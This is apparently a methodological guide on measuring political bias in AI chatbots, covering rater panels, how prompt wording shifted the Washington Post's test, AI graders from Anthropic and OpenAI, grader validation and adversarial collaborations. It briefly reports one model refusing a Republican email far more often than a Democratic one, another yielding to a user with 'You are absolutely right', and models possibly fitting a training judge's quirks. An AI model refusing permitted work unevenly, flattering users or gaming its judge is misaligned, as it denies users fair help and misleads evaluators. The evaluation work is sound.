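In these results, the raters' party changed the size of the finding more often than its direction. Suppose Republicans place an answer 0.6 points left of neutral and Democrats place it 0.2 points left. An all-Republican panel would report a slant three times as large as an all-Democratic panel, and a balanced panel would report 0.4, but all three would say the answer leaned left. For the two models in which Democrats saw no left slant, the choice of panel could determine whether the evaluator reported any slant.

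In the later round, all three groups rated answers they saw as unslanted higher in quality than answers they saw as slanted either way, though partisans liked answers slanted toward their own side more than their opponents did. Hall concludes that Americans do not want AI that merely echoes their views. But the same people judged both slant and quality, so someone who disliked an answer for another reason might have called it both biased and poor. In the study by Stray and colleagues, where the researchers decided which answers were one-sided, people approved slightly more of answers that argued their own side. The preference for neutral answers may therefore depend partly on who decides what counts as neutral.

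### Asking a model to be neutral

In a first-round experiment, the researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Participants found the resulting answers less slanted and better. Harrison reports that these answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that states remain divided. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

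This is stronger evidence than the quality ratings because the researchers changed the answers. But it doesn't show that the new answers were more accurate or complete. Adding cautious words could raise approval of a model's answers without improving its arguments.

The researchers warn that perceived slant should be only one of several criteria for judging political answers. They chose topics that involve competing values and cannot be settled by facts, so their results may not apply to prompts with a correct answer. Hall told Harrison that readers might hear bias in the tone of "I'll just tell you facts", and planned to test prompts on which the facts are clear. Hall also noted that a neutral stance can favour the status quo, and that some facts or principles may need to outweigh readers' perceptions.

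### How instructions changed the Washington Post's result

The Washington Post's test in June 2026, which used a reporter instead of a panel to sort the answers, shows how much a finding can depend on the instructions given to a model. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of each model's answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
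|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 percent |
| Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab | 50 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 percent |
| Grok 4.3 | 40 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 percent |

The Post sorted 30 answers per model, so each answer counted for 3.3 percentage points. Claude and Grok differed by only one answer, while GPT and Gemini differed by 22, far too many to dismiss as chance.

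The replication on LessWrong described earlier changed the Post's instructions while keeping the same models. Its results for Claude help to show what the instructions did:

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80 percent | 38 percent |
| No 30-word limit | 62 percent | 17 percent |
| No instructions on length or style | 34 percent | 9 percent |
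| No such instructions and no fringe questions | 16 percent | 0 percent |

GPT gave more one-sided answers than Claude in every version. This supports the Post's ranking of the two but not its estimate of the size of the problem, since removing the instructions cut GPT's figure by 46 percentage points. As a rough comparison, replacing a balanced panel with an all-liberal one would raise GPT's approval score in the study by Stray and colleagues by 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. The two measures are different, but evaluators who spend far more time balancing a panel than writing the instructions are probably dividing their time badly.

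The replication's author suspects that the word "essay" in the instruction "Do not give the essay a title" encouraged the models to argue for one side. This is only a possible explanation, because the differences between the wordings were within the margin of error. Evaluators can test for such effects by trying several phrasings before they collect ratings.

Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers under the same word limit, so balance is possible within it. The Post's figure for GPT is therefore evidence of what the model leaves out when space is short, but it is a poor estimate of what people see when they ask a question without a limit.

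The replication found the result that OpenAI said it could not reproduce, but the drop in Claude's figure from 38 to 9 percent supports Anthropic's objection about ordinary use.

The question about conquering new territory also exposed a weakness in the scoring rule. According to The Decoder, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that conquest could strengthen the US economy. The rule counted that answer as more balanced than one that simply opposed conquest.

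### Signs of a badly recruited or badly led panel

A reader who finds several of these signs in a published evaluation should give its result less weight:

- The evaluator does not name the panel company or explain how people joined.
- The advertisement told people which party or opinion would get them a place.
- The sides have equal numbers but differ sharply in age, education or strength of support.
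- Attention checks were the only protection against fake respondents.
- Screening removed many more people from one side, and the evaluator did not replace them.
- Raters could see the model's name, or everyone read the answers in the same order.
- The questions asked about bias in only one direction, or the introduction told raters what the evaluator expected to find.
- The evaluator calls models left-leaning or right-leaning after asking raters only to compare them with one another.
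- The evaluator tried a single set of instructions and did not publish its exact wording.

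## Decide whether an AI model can do the rating

Human raters are slow and expensive. Stray and colleagues needed 7,434 people to rate 1,600 answers, with about 19 raters per answer. Anthropic's test of political bias covered 16,200 answers from six models, which would take some 300,000 ratings at the same rate. Companies therefore use AI graders, which can score a set this large quickly and apply the same written instructions to every new model. But an AI grader can replace a balanced panel only if its ratings match those of people on both sides.

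### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built from pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political sides. One pair, for example, concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria:

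- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with caveats or counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Claude ran with its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes guidance on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

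A model can score high even if its individual answers are not balanced. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its responses. If a model writes an equally forceful essay for each side, the pair passes, but a user who asks for one essay sees only one side. The raters in the study by Stray and colleagues judged single answers rather than pairs.

### What agreement between graders shows

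Anthropic also had other models regrade some of the answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92 percent. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed 85 percent of the time, and Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers pass. If two graders each passed 90 percent of pairs at random, they would still agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

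kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 92 percent agreement and those pass rates, kappa is only 0.56. If the human graders had each passed 60 percent of their pairs, their 85 percent agreement would give a higher kappa of 0.69. The published percentages therefore don't show whether people or models were more consistent. They also don't show how often the AI graders agreed with the human ones, which matters more in deciding whether AI can replace a panel.

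The graders' disagreements had little to do with party. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a sample of 250 prompts, Claude's and GPT-5's scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex and people disagreed. Claude marked such pairs as failures because the answer did not do what the user had asked. A balanced panel might also disagree about whether to pass such pairs, so the evaluator should settle this in the instructions.

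### OpenAI's charged prompts

OpenAI tests whether a loaded question leads to a biased answer. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: liberal charged, liberal neutral, neutral, conservative neutral and conservative charged. On immigration, the liberal charged version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", while the conservative charged version begins "Our country is being invaded". The neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

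GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

1. Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
2. Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
3. Presenting political opinions as the model's own.
4. Emphasising one side when the user has not asked for a one-sided answer.
5. Refusing a political question without a valid reason.

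The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. OpenAI checked the grader with reference answers it had written to illustrate its own standard of objectivity. Even these scored above zero, so a score of 0.1 does not mean that a tenth of answers were biased. The check can show that the grader applies OpenAI's standard correctly, but not that Democrats and Republicans accept that standard.

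OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly charged conservative ones. The models may respond differently to the two sides, or the liberal prompts may have been more inflammatory. Before grading starts, a balanced panel could rate how heated each prompt is so that the evaluator can match the two sets.

OpenAI's estimate for ordinary use, under 0.01 percent, is a share of all ChatGPT responses, not just political ones. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75 percent of those in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share were the same for ChatGPT, a rough conversion would put OpenAI's figure at less than 0.2 percent of political responses. That is still far below the shares of one-sided answers from GPT-5.5 in the Washington Post's test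 and its replication, so the different denominator explains only part of the disagreement. Much of the rest probably comes from how the prompts were chosen and how bias was defined.

### The latest scores

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company's October post on the midterms reported 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site checked five Anthropic pages and did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the new result.

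If the October test used 1,350 pairs, as the first one did, a rise from 95 to 99 percent is too large to be due to chance. But the rise could come from fairer answers, a more lenient grader or easier prompts. Later models may also have seen the test in training, since Anthropic published the prompts in November 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5, which suggests some real improvement, although Anthropic used its own measure.

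The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 pairs of its own and had models from outside Anthropic grade them. Qwen passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while Gemini passed each on 35. With so few pairs, the true pass rates could be as low as 82 percent, so the test can't distinguish a rate of 99 percent from one of 95 percent.

One of its other results shows why an evaluator should collect several answers to each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused to write the Republican version of an email in 7 of 10 attempts, but the Democratic version in only 1 of 10. At those rates, an evaluator who asked once for each version would get the same outcome for both, and miss the difference, about a third of the time.

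OpenAI has not published a comparable update. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), revised on October 20, refers to the earlier evaluation but gives no new score.

### Objections to self-grading

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall calls the two companies' studies "serious and methodologically thoughtful" but objects to the companies using their own models as graders. A model that acquired a political lean in training may be unable to detect it, just as partisans rarely think of themselves as biased. As described earlier, AI grades also often differ from the public's perceptions, and people are unlikely to trust self-grading.

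Anthropic's results show no obvious favouritism, since Sonnet 4.5 gave Gemini and Grok higher scores than it gave itself. But all the models could still share a blind spot, and a grader from another company would not reveal it if that grader had learned from similar text and similar human feedback.

AI grades can differ from public perceptions. Grok 4 scored 96 percent in Anthropic's test, yet Americans in Hall's survey of major models from about the same time saw Grok as the most left-leaning. Both findings could be correct, because a model can help each side equally when asked to argue its case and still lean left when asked an open question about the death penalty. An AI grader may be adequate for counting refusals, but that does not show that it can predict whether conservatives will find an answer fair.

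Trust is harder to earn when a company has an obvious reason to want a good score. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Developers have responded to this problem by publishing details of their methods. Anthropic released its prompts and grader instructions so that others could rerun the test, and argues that a shared standard would benefit the industry. It also used GPT-5 as a second grader so that the results would not depend only on Claude. OpenAI published its definitions, sample prompts and a simplified version of its grader's instructions.

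Publishing the test lets sceptics rerun it without trusting Anthropic. Using a rival company's model as the grader also helps, because the rival has no reason to favour Claude. But anyone who reuses Anthropic's instructions also adopts its definition of fairness, and neither measure will win over people who distrust automated graders in general.

### Graders' own political errors

The best evidence here on graders' errors is the news-labelling audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, described earlier, in which AI models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models rated about 1,000 articles on a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). On average, their labels were 0.26 points too far left. They correctly identified 42.4 percent of articles in the "left" category but only 25.5 percent in the "right" category, and the gap was wider at the extremes.

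An article at either end of the scale can only be mislabelled toward the other end, so the average errors show where the models placed it. On average, they rated far-right articles +1.12, close to "lean right", and far-left articles −1.70, close to "left". A grader with these errors would tend to overstate a chatbot's left slant and miss much of any right slant. One would not expect this from a left-leaning grader that mistakes its own views for the centre.

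Sakhawat and colleagues also found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.065) between the models' economic views, as measured by questionnaires, and their mistakes on economic news. Choosing a grader because it scores near the centre on a political quiz is therefore unlikely to help.

The labels this audit treated as correct were uncertain because they came from ratings of news outlets, not of individual articles. A fairly neutral report from a far-right outlet would count as far-right. The models also received only the headline and opening paragraph, so some of their apparent errors may have been reasonable readings of the text. Errors on news articles also may not carry over to chatbot answers.

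### Panels of several models

Using graders from several companies can reduce the influence of any one of them. Vetto, which sells AI evaluations, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast as graders. A fifth model played users who argued about politics with a chatbot for 26 to 30 messages. The graders then decided by majority whether the chatbot had met standards such as keeping its position under pressure and not adopting the user's loaded language.

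The four graders all agreed on 55 to 66 percent of verdicts, depending on the chatbot. They also differed in strictness. Gemini passed Grok 4.3 on 80 percent of the checks, while Claude passed it on 62 percent. But all four ranked the chatbots in the same order.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found that different AI judges produced the same ranking. The researchers asked models to argue for and against matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. One judge used a list of 38 manipulation techniques to compare the rhetoric of the two answers, and another scored each answer's helpfulness. Seven leading models scored only 25 to 47 percent for consistent rhetoric, far below the roughly 95 percent that most models scored for even-handedness in Anthropic's test.

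Agreement within each test might suggest that the rankings are reliable, but the tests contradict each other. This table compares the average of the two consistency scores from Phan and colleagues, the share of Vetto's checks that each model passed, and the share of one-sided left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test:

| Model | Average consistency (higher is better) | Vetto's checks passed (higher is better) | Only left-leaning arguments (lower is better) |
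|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 percent | 34 percent | 80 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 percent | 30 percent | 7 percent |
| Grok 4.3 | 48 percent | 72 percent | 40 percent |

Grok 4.3 came first in Vetto's test but last among the leading models in the test by Phan and colleagues. Gemini came last in Vetto's test but gave the fewest one-sided answers in the Post's test. The results differ partly because Vetto measured behaviour under sustained pressure. In one conversation with a Democratic user about the economy, Gemini first said that both sides could point to different figures, but ten turns later it told the user, "You are absolutely right." Switching AI graders changed the rankings much less than switching tests did.

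A panel of models from four companies is not politically balanced in the way that a panel of five Democrats and five Republicans is. When Sakhawat and colleagues gave questionnaires to 26 models, 96.3 percent fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, and none fell in either right-wing quarter. The Political Compass is a flawed measure, but these results do not suggest that models from different companies represent opposing sides. An evaluator also cannot rely on a model's branding, because even Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers to the Post.

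Using several AI graders can reduce a company's influence over its own score, but adding more doesn't remove an error they share, which is also true of human raters. Vetto balanced its simulated users across nine combinations of economic and social views but did not balance its graders. It acknowledges that the graders may have political leanings and suggests politically balanced panels as a possible improvement.

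### Simulated partisans

If an evaluator tried to create the missing balance by telling one AI grader to judge as a liberal and another as a conservative, the ratings would depend largely on those instructions. Westwood's survey-taking agent, for example, almost always backed the Republican side when told to favour it. An evaluator could make simulated conservatives more or less hostile to an answer by changing a few words of the instructions, and might not know which version resembled real conservatives.

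Running the conservative grader 100 times is also no substitute for asking 100 conservatives. Every rating depends on how the same model represents conservative views, so the ratings are a poor guide to disagreements among real conservatives, such as whether an abortion ban should have exceptions.

Phan and colleagues used partisan instructions to generate examples instead of verdicts. For each topic in their training data, a model wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. A judge then placed new answers on a five-point scale between the two, with 3 as the midpoint. People can inspect the examples that define this midpoint. If the left-leaning example is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, an answer halfway between them will lean right, so people from each side should check that the examples are equally strong.

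Phan and colleagues trained their model with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge but used GPT-5.5 for the reported scores, another precaution that other developers could copy. A model may learn to produce answers that fit the quirks of the judge used in training, and the same judge would then score those answers too highly.

Before relying on an AI model to simulate partisan raters, an evaluator could check whether it reproduces known human results, such as each side's average approval of GPT's default and two-sided answers in the study by Stray and colleagues. The simulated raters should come close to all four averages without having seen them. Even if they do, the evaluator should test them on new answers, because a recent model may have learned the published results in training.

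### Validate the grader against people on each side

An AI grader can be useful without being politically neutral, as long as the evaluator knows how its verdicts differ from people's. The following procedure measures this separately for each side:

1. Draw 500 answers at random from the full set that the grader will score.
2. Recruit 22 people from each side of the issue to judge whether each answer is fair. Give them and the grader the same question. This takes 22,000 ratings, fewer than Stray and colleagues collected.
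3. Split each side's raters at random into two groups of 11, and count how often the two groups' majority verdicts match. This shows how much agreement is possible among people on that side.
4. Count how often the grader's verdict matches the first group's.
5. Compare the two rates. Before collecting any ratings, publish the largest shortfall that the grader may have on either side.

Suppose the evaluator allows a shortfall of 10 percentage points, including the margin of error, and gets these invented results:

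| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two groups of raters | 88 percent | 86 percent |
| Agreement between the grader and the first group | 86 percent | 74 percent |
| Shortfall | 2 points | 12 points |

With 500 answers, the margin of error on each shortfall is about five points. The grader passes with liberals, because the true shortfall is unlikely to exceed seven points, which is within the limit of 10. It fails with conservatives. Reporting only the average agreement, 80 percent, would have hidden that failure. With 200 answers, the margin would be about eight points, too wide for a 10-point limit to be practical.

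The 10-point limit is a judgment and should depend on how the ratings will be used. A company looking for problems during development can tolerate more error than one that wants to advertise its model as neutral. If nearly every answer passes, a grader that approves everything will have high agreement, so the evaluator should report kappa as well. Testing the grader on a separate set of deliberately one-sided answers, half arguing for each side, can show whether it misses one kind of slant more often than the other.

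If the grader fails, the evaluator can rewrite its instructions and repeat the test, but with new answers. On the same 500 answers, the grader might pass only because the new instructions happen to fit them. If it fails again, people should do the rating.

The human sample can also correct the grader's averages. Suppose the grader predicts how much conservatives will approve of each answer on a 0-to-1 scale. The correction is:

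corrected average = grader's average for all answers + (people's average − grader's average on the sample)

If the grader predicts that conservatives will give all the answers an average of 0.70 and the sample an average of 0.71, but real conservatives give the sample 0.62, the grader's average for the sample is 0.09 too high, and the corrected average for all the answers is 0.61. The evaluator would do the same for liberals. The correction works because the sample is random, but it corrects only the average and does not show which individual answers the grader got wrong.

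To compare models, the evaluator needs a separate correction for each, since a grader might overrate one model's style and underrate another's. With six models, 500 answers leave only about 83 per model, which is enough to correct a large error but not to tell whether a lead of one or two hundredths is real. The evaluator should repeat the validation whenever the grader, its instructions or the models under test change. The evaluator should publish each score with the grader's name and version, the number of prompts, the margin of error and the grader's agreement with people on each side.

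## Bring opposing experts into one study

Balancing the raters, or checking an AI grader against them, controls only who judges the answers. Experts still choose the questions, instructions and analysis, and their choices may favor their own side. One remedy is an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by researchers who expect opposite results. Such studies take a lot of work, so an evaluator should first ask whether experts' politics change their findings.

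### Whether experts' politics change their results

The most direct evidence comes from research on immigration, not AI. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers worked in 71 teams. Every team used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and unemployment benefits. Before analysing the data, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

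The teams produced 1,253 statistical models to estimate how much public support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Support fell by about 7 percentage points or more in a tenth of the models and rose by about 5 points or more in another tenth.

Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and nine as anti-immigration. After they adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size, the pro-immigration teams' estimates averaged 8.5 points higher than the anti-immigration teams'.

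Most of the gap seemed to come from how the teams designed their analyses. Five decisions accounted for 68 percent of the gap. They included which countries to cover and whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by net arrivals. No single decision mattered much, but some combinations did. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the lowest estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest.

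Participants also scored one another's designs without knowing who made them or what results they gave. Moderate teams scored highest, at 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. An unusual design can be closer to the truth, so a low score does not prove that it was wrong.

Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory. They could not assign political views at random, and nine anti-immigration teams are too few for a precise estimate. Some anti-immigration researchers may also have hidden their views because they knew the organisers would see their answers.

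### How four teams could change the finding

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but concluded that the link was a statistical artefact. Their main objection is that Borjas and Breznau, in adjusting for discipline, sorted the teams into categories so specific that four teams effectively dropped out of the comparison. Those teams had supplied 80 estimates that contradicted the link.

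The problem arises because adjusting for discipline means comparing teams within the same category. A team that is alone in its category has nobody to be compared with, so its result can't affect the estimated link between politics and findings. An invented example with six teams shows how much this can matter:

| Team | Discipline | View of immigration | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sociology | Pro | +4 |
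| B | Sociology | Anti | −2 |
| C | Political science | Pro | +3 |
| D | Political science | Anti | −3 |
| E | Mixed, led by an economist | Anti | +6 |
| F | Mixed, led by a psychologist | Pro | −6 |

The pro-immigration team's estimate is 6 points higher in both sociology and political science. Teams E and F are each alone in their category, so they don't count toward the result, which is a gap of 6 points. If the analyst instead puts E and F into one "mixed" category, the pro-immigration team's estimate in that category is 12 points lower. The three gaps (6, 6 and −12) then average zero, so the link disappears.

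Auspurg and Brüderl also objected that Borjas and Breznau had measured the outcome and weighted the models differently from an earlier paper Breznau co-wrote using the same data. When they went back to the earlier paper's choices, they also found no detectable link. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes the reanalysis at length, Auspurg and Brüderl set up the analysis in 84 different ways and found the link indistinguishable from zero in 81. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred setup and two close variants.

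Another warning sign is that the link was weak before the adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials* (2026) report a gap of about 5 points with no adjustments, which was not statistically significant, and about 10 points after adjusting for discipline alone. An adjustment can reveal a real link that was hidden, but researchers should be able to explain what hid it. Borjas and Breznau argue that disciplines differ in their methods and perhaps in their politics, which is a reason to adjust for discipline but does not explain why discipline would have hidden the link.

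### The authors' reply and what survives

Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*. They say the claim of a coding error is false and that nothing in the reanalysis requires them to correct their conclusions. Their supplement offers some support, because the gap was 6.8 points and still statistically significant when they classified teams only by the lead author's discipline.

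They had also run 883 specifications of their own and found a significant link in 88 percent of them. Both pairs of researchers tested the finding in many ways on the same data and got opposite results because they disagreed about which tests were reasonable.

Their standards of proof were also loose. Borjas and Breznau counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10 percent of the time. The usual limit in many fields is 5 percent, although economists often mark results at 10 percent too. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The new rule in economics* that a table in the reply marks results at 20 percent. Gelman thinks the data are noisy and the authors should say so.

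Neither side disputes that the experiment still shows competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data. The claim that their politics explain part of the difference is unproven. That finding depends on how analysts classify four of 71 teams, so it is too fragile to rely on, whether or not the classification was an error. But the reanalysis does not show that politics had no effect, because nine anti-immigration teams are too few to rule out a modest one.

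Experiments on how experts judge other people's research provide firmer evidence. Borjas and Breznau describe one from 1975 in which psychologists reviewed versions of a manuscript comparing student activists with other students. The versions differed only in their conclusions. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript higher when it found that the activists had greater well-being. In a later Norwegian experiment, researchers rated a fictitious study's design higher when its conclusion supported left-liberal views. Both experiments assigned the conclusions at random, so other differences between the manuscripts can't explain the results.

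AI evaluators therefore have good reason to worry that experts will be too lenient with methods that produce results they like. A liberal may not look closely at the prompts when a test finds that a chatbot is politically neutral, and a conservative may be just as lenient when a test finds that it leans left.

### The steps of an adversarial collaboration

The dispute over immigration research followed the usual pattern in which one side publishes, the other criticises and the first side replies. By then, nobody could agree on the analysis without knowing whom it would favour. An adversarial collaboration moves the argument to the start:

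1. **Agree on the claim.** Both sides write down the disagreement in a sentence that each considers fair. They may find that they have been using the same word for different things.
2. **Write down rival predictions.** Each side states what result it expects and what result would count against it.
3. **Design a test that both accept.** Either side can reject a measure or a question that it considers biased, and has to explain why.
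4. **Choose a referee.** This person, often called an arbiter, settles disputes over the design and keeps the work moving. Both sides must trust the referee.
5. **Fix the analysis.** The researchers publish a dated plan before collecting data, including who will run the analysis and how they will handle missing or unclear results.
6. **Publish the result, whatever it is.** A joint paper reports what the study found. Each side can add a separate comment where they still disagree about what it means.

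Neither side has to be neutral, because each has a motive to look for choices in the study's design that favour the other, much as partisan fact-checkers look for errors by their opponents. A method that survives both sides' objections is less likely to favour either.

### A collaboration on political rigidity

Psychologists used this procedure to study whether conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs than liberals. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), the team included supporters of three theories: that conservatives are more rigid, that both sides are about equally rigid, and that people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates.

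The researchers first listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity. Each researcher then independently scored every measure for quality and for whether it partly measured ideology itself. The only measure that satisfied everyone was how far people change their beliefs after seeing evidence.

They then wrote 26 pairs of political statements, most with one that liberals would like and one that conservatives would like. In one pair, the first was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. About 2,000 Americans rated statements in a preliminary test. The researchers used the ratings to choose four pairs that they all considered fair, and to find sources of evidence that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally.

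In the main studies, which had 6,181 participants in total, people rated the accuracy of each statement from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting it, and rated it again. A moderator who had no part in the design ran all the analyses. The average changes toward the evidence were similar on both sides:

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 20.4 points | 17.7 points |
| Second study | 14.7 points | 12.8 points |

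People with more extreme views also changed their minds slightly less than others. The researchers agreed on the size and direction of these differences, which they described as very small, but did not fully agree on what they meant. Bowes and colleagues write that supporters of the first theory could see the results as confirming it, because conservatives were consistently a little more rigid. Supporters of the second could say that a difference this small amounts to equality.

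The team had chosen not to set a cut-off in advance for how large a difference would matter, because it considered any cut-off arbitrary and found no suitable benchmark in earlier research. It also planned to interpret the results together. But without a cut-off, both sides could keep their theories. AI evaluators can avoid this problem more easily because they often measure something with a plain meaning, such as the percentage of answers that give only one side. They should agree on a cut-off before seeing any results, even if it is partly arbitrary.

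Mutual vetoes also narrow what a study can test. Here they eliminated 43 of the 44 measures, leaving one, so the study provides little evidence about other kinds of rigidity. In an evaluation of a chatbot, two opponents might strike out every question about abortion because neither trusts the other's wording. The remaining test would look fair but omit one of the subjects on which people most want to know how the chatbot behaves. The referee should record what each side removed, and the paper should list it.

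### What participants say about the method

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, mainly because the two sides had to agree on definitions and methods before starting. One participant was anxious early on because their opponent was "roughly 10 times more accomplished". A similar imbalance could arise if an AI company's research team worked with a single outside critic, particularly if the company controlled access to the model.

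The participants thought the effort was worthwhile. Most rated the result better than their other work, and none rated it worse. Serious conflict was rare. One scholar had found the usual exchange of article, comment and reply "much more confrontational" than the collaboration. Of the 29 participants, 18 were eager to take part in another adversarial collaboration, and nine would do so only under the right conditions.

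Changes of mind were less common. About 34 percent reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured the opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. The losing side is therefore unlikely to say it was wrong, so a more realistic aim for an evaluator is a result that both sides accept as accurate, even if they interpret it differently.

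These accounts probably make the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. The researchers knew of one failed project, whose members gave up on a joint paper and published separately, but none of them took part. Other projects may have failed without any public record. Participants also rated the quality of their own work.

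The participants' advice is still useful to anyone setting up such a project. They recommended choosing opponents who are willing to learn, writing an agreement that serves "almost as a contract", and including junior researchers, who often have less invested in either theory. The three arbiters in the survey described keeping projects going by pausing heated meetings, negotiating with each side separately by email, and chasing people who missed deadlines. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favouring either side.

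Some people may avoid the method because they suspect their theory would fail. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its main proponents refuse. An AI evaluator could do the same if a company will not take part. A former employee or an independent researcher who thinks the company's model is fair could represent that view, although the paper should make clear that the company did not choose this person.

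### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

Research on Wikipedia suggests that opponents can work well together even without a formal agreement. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Stevens, 2017) summarises a study by Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues of about 400,000 teams of editors. The researchers inferred editors' politics from whether they contributed more to liberal or conservative articles, and confirmed with a survey that this matched party identification. An algorithm rated the quality of each team's article by Wikipedia's guidelines.

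Teams that balanced strongly liberal and strongly conservative editors produced better articles than politically uniform teams. The advantage appeared in articles on politics, social issues and science, and was largest for politics and smallest for science.

The way editors argued on their discussion pages may explain this. Mixed teams argued more, but about fewer topics, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. Their debates were also less hostile than those of uniform or lopsided teams. But some editors complained of having to persuade stubborn opponents of obvious points.

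The evidence has two important limits. Editors chose which articles to work on, so the mixed teams may have attracted people who were unusually good at working with opponents. Stevens acknowledges that assigning people to mixed teams might not bring the same benefit. The algorithm measured how well articles met Wikipedia's standards, not whether each claim was true or each side would call the article fair. The summary appeared on the website of Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for more political diversity in universities and cites the study in support of its aims.

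The most useful lesson for AI evaluation is probably the value of written rules. Wikipedia editors who disagree can point to a policy on sources or neutral wording. Experts who write test questions together would need something similar, such as a rule that every loaded question must have an equally loaded counterpart from the other side. Without such rules, the more persistent side might wear the other down.

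### A joint protocol for testing GPT-5.5

Suppose two researchers, Ruiz and Park, disagree about whether GPT-5.5 leans left. Ruiz believes the Washington Post was right to find a strong lean, while Park believes the Post's instructions produced most of that lean. They write one protocol together instead of publishing rival tests.

Ruiz and Park first discover that they mean different things by "leans left". Ruiz means that the model leaves out conservative arguments, while Park means that readers see its answers as liberal. They agree to test Ruiz's meaning, because the Post's finding was about arguments. They will label each answer "left-only" if it gives only left-leaning arguments, "right-only" if it gives only right-leaning ones, and "neither" otherwise. The model's lean is the percentage of left-only answers minus the percentage of right-only answers.

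**The predictions.** Ruiz predicts a lean of more than 20 percentage points, and Park predicts one of less than 10 points in either direction.

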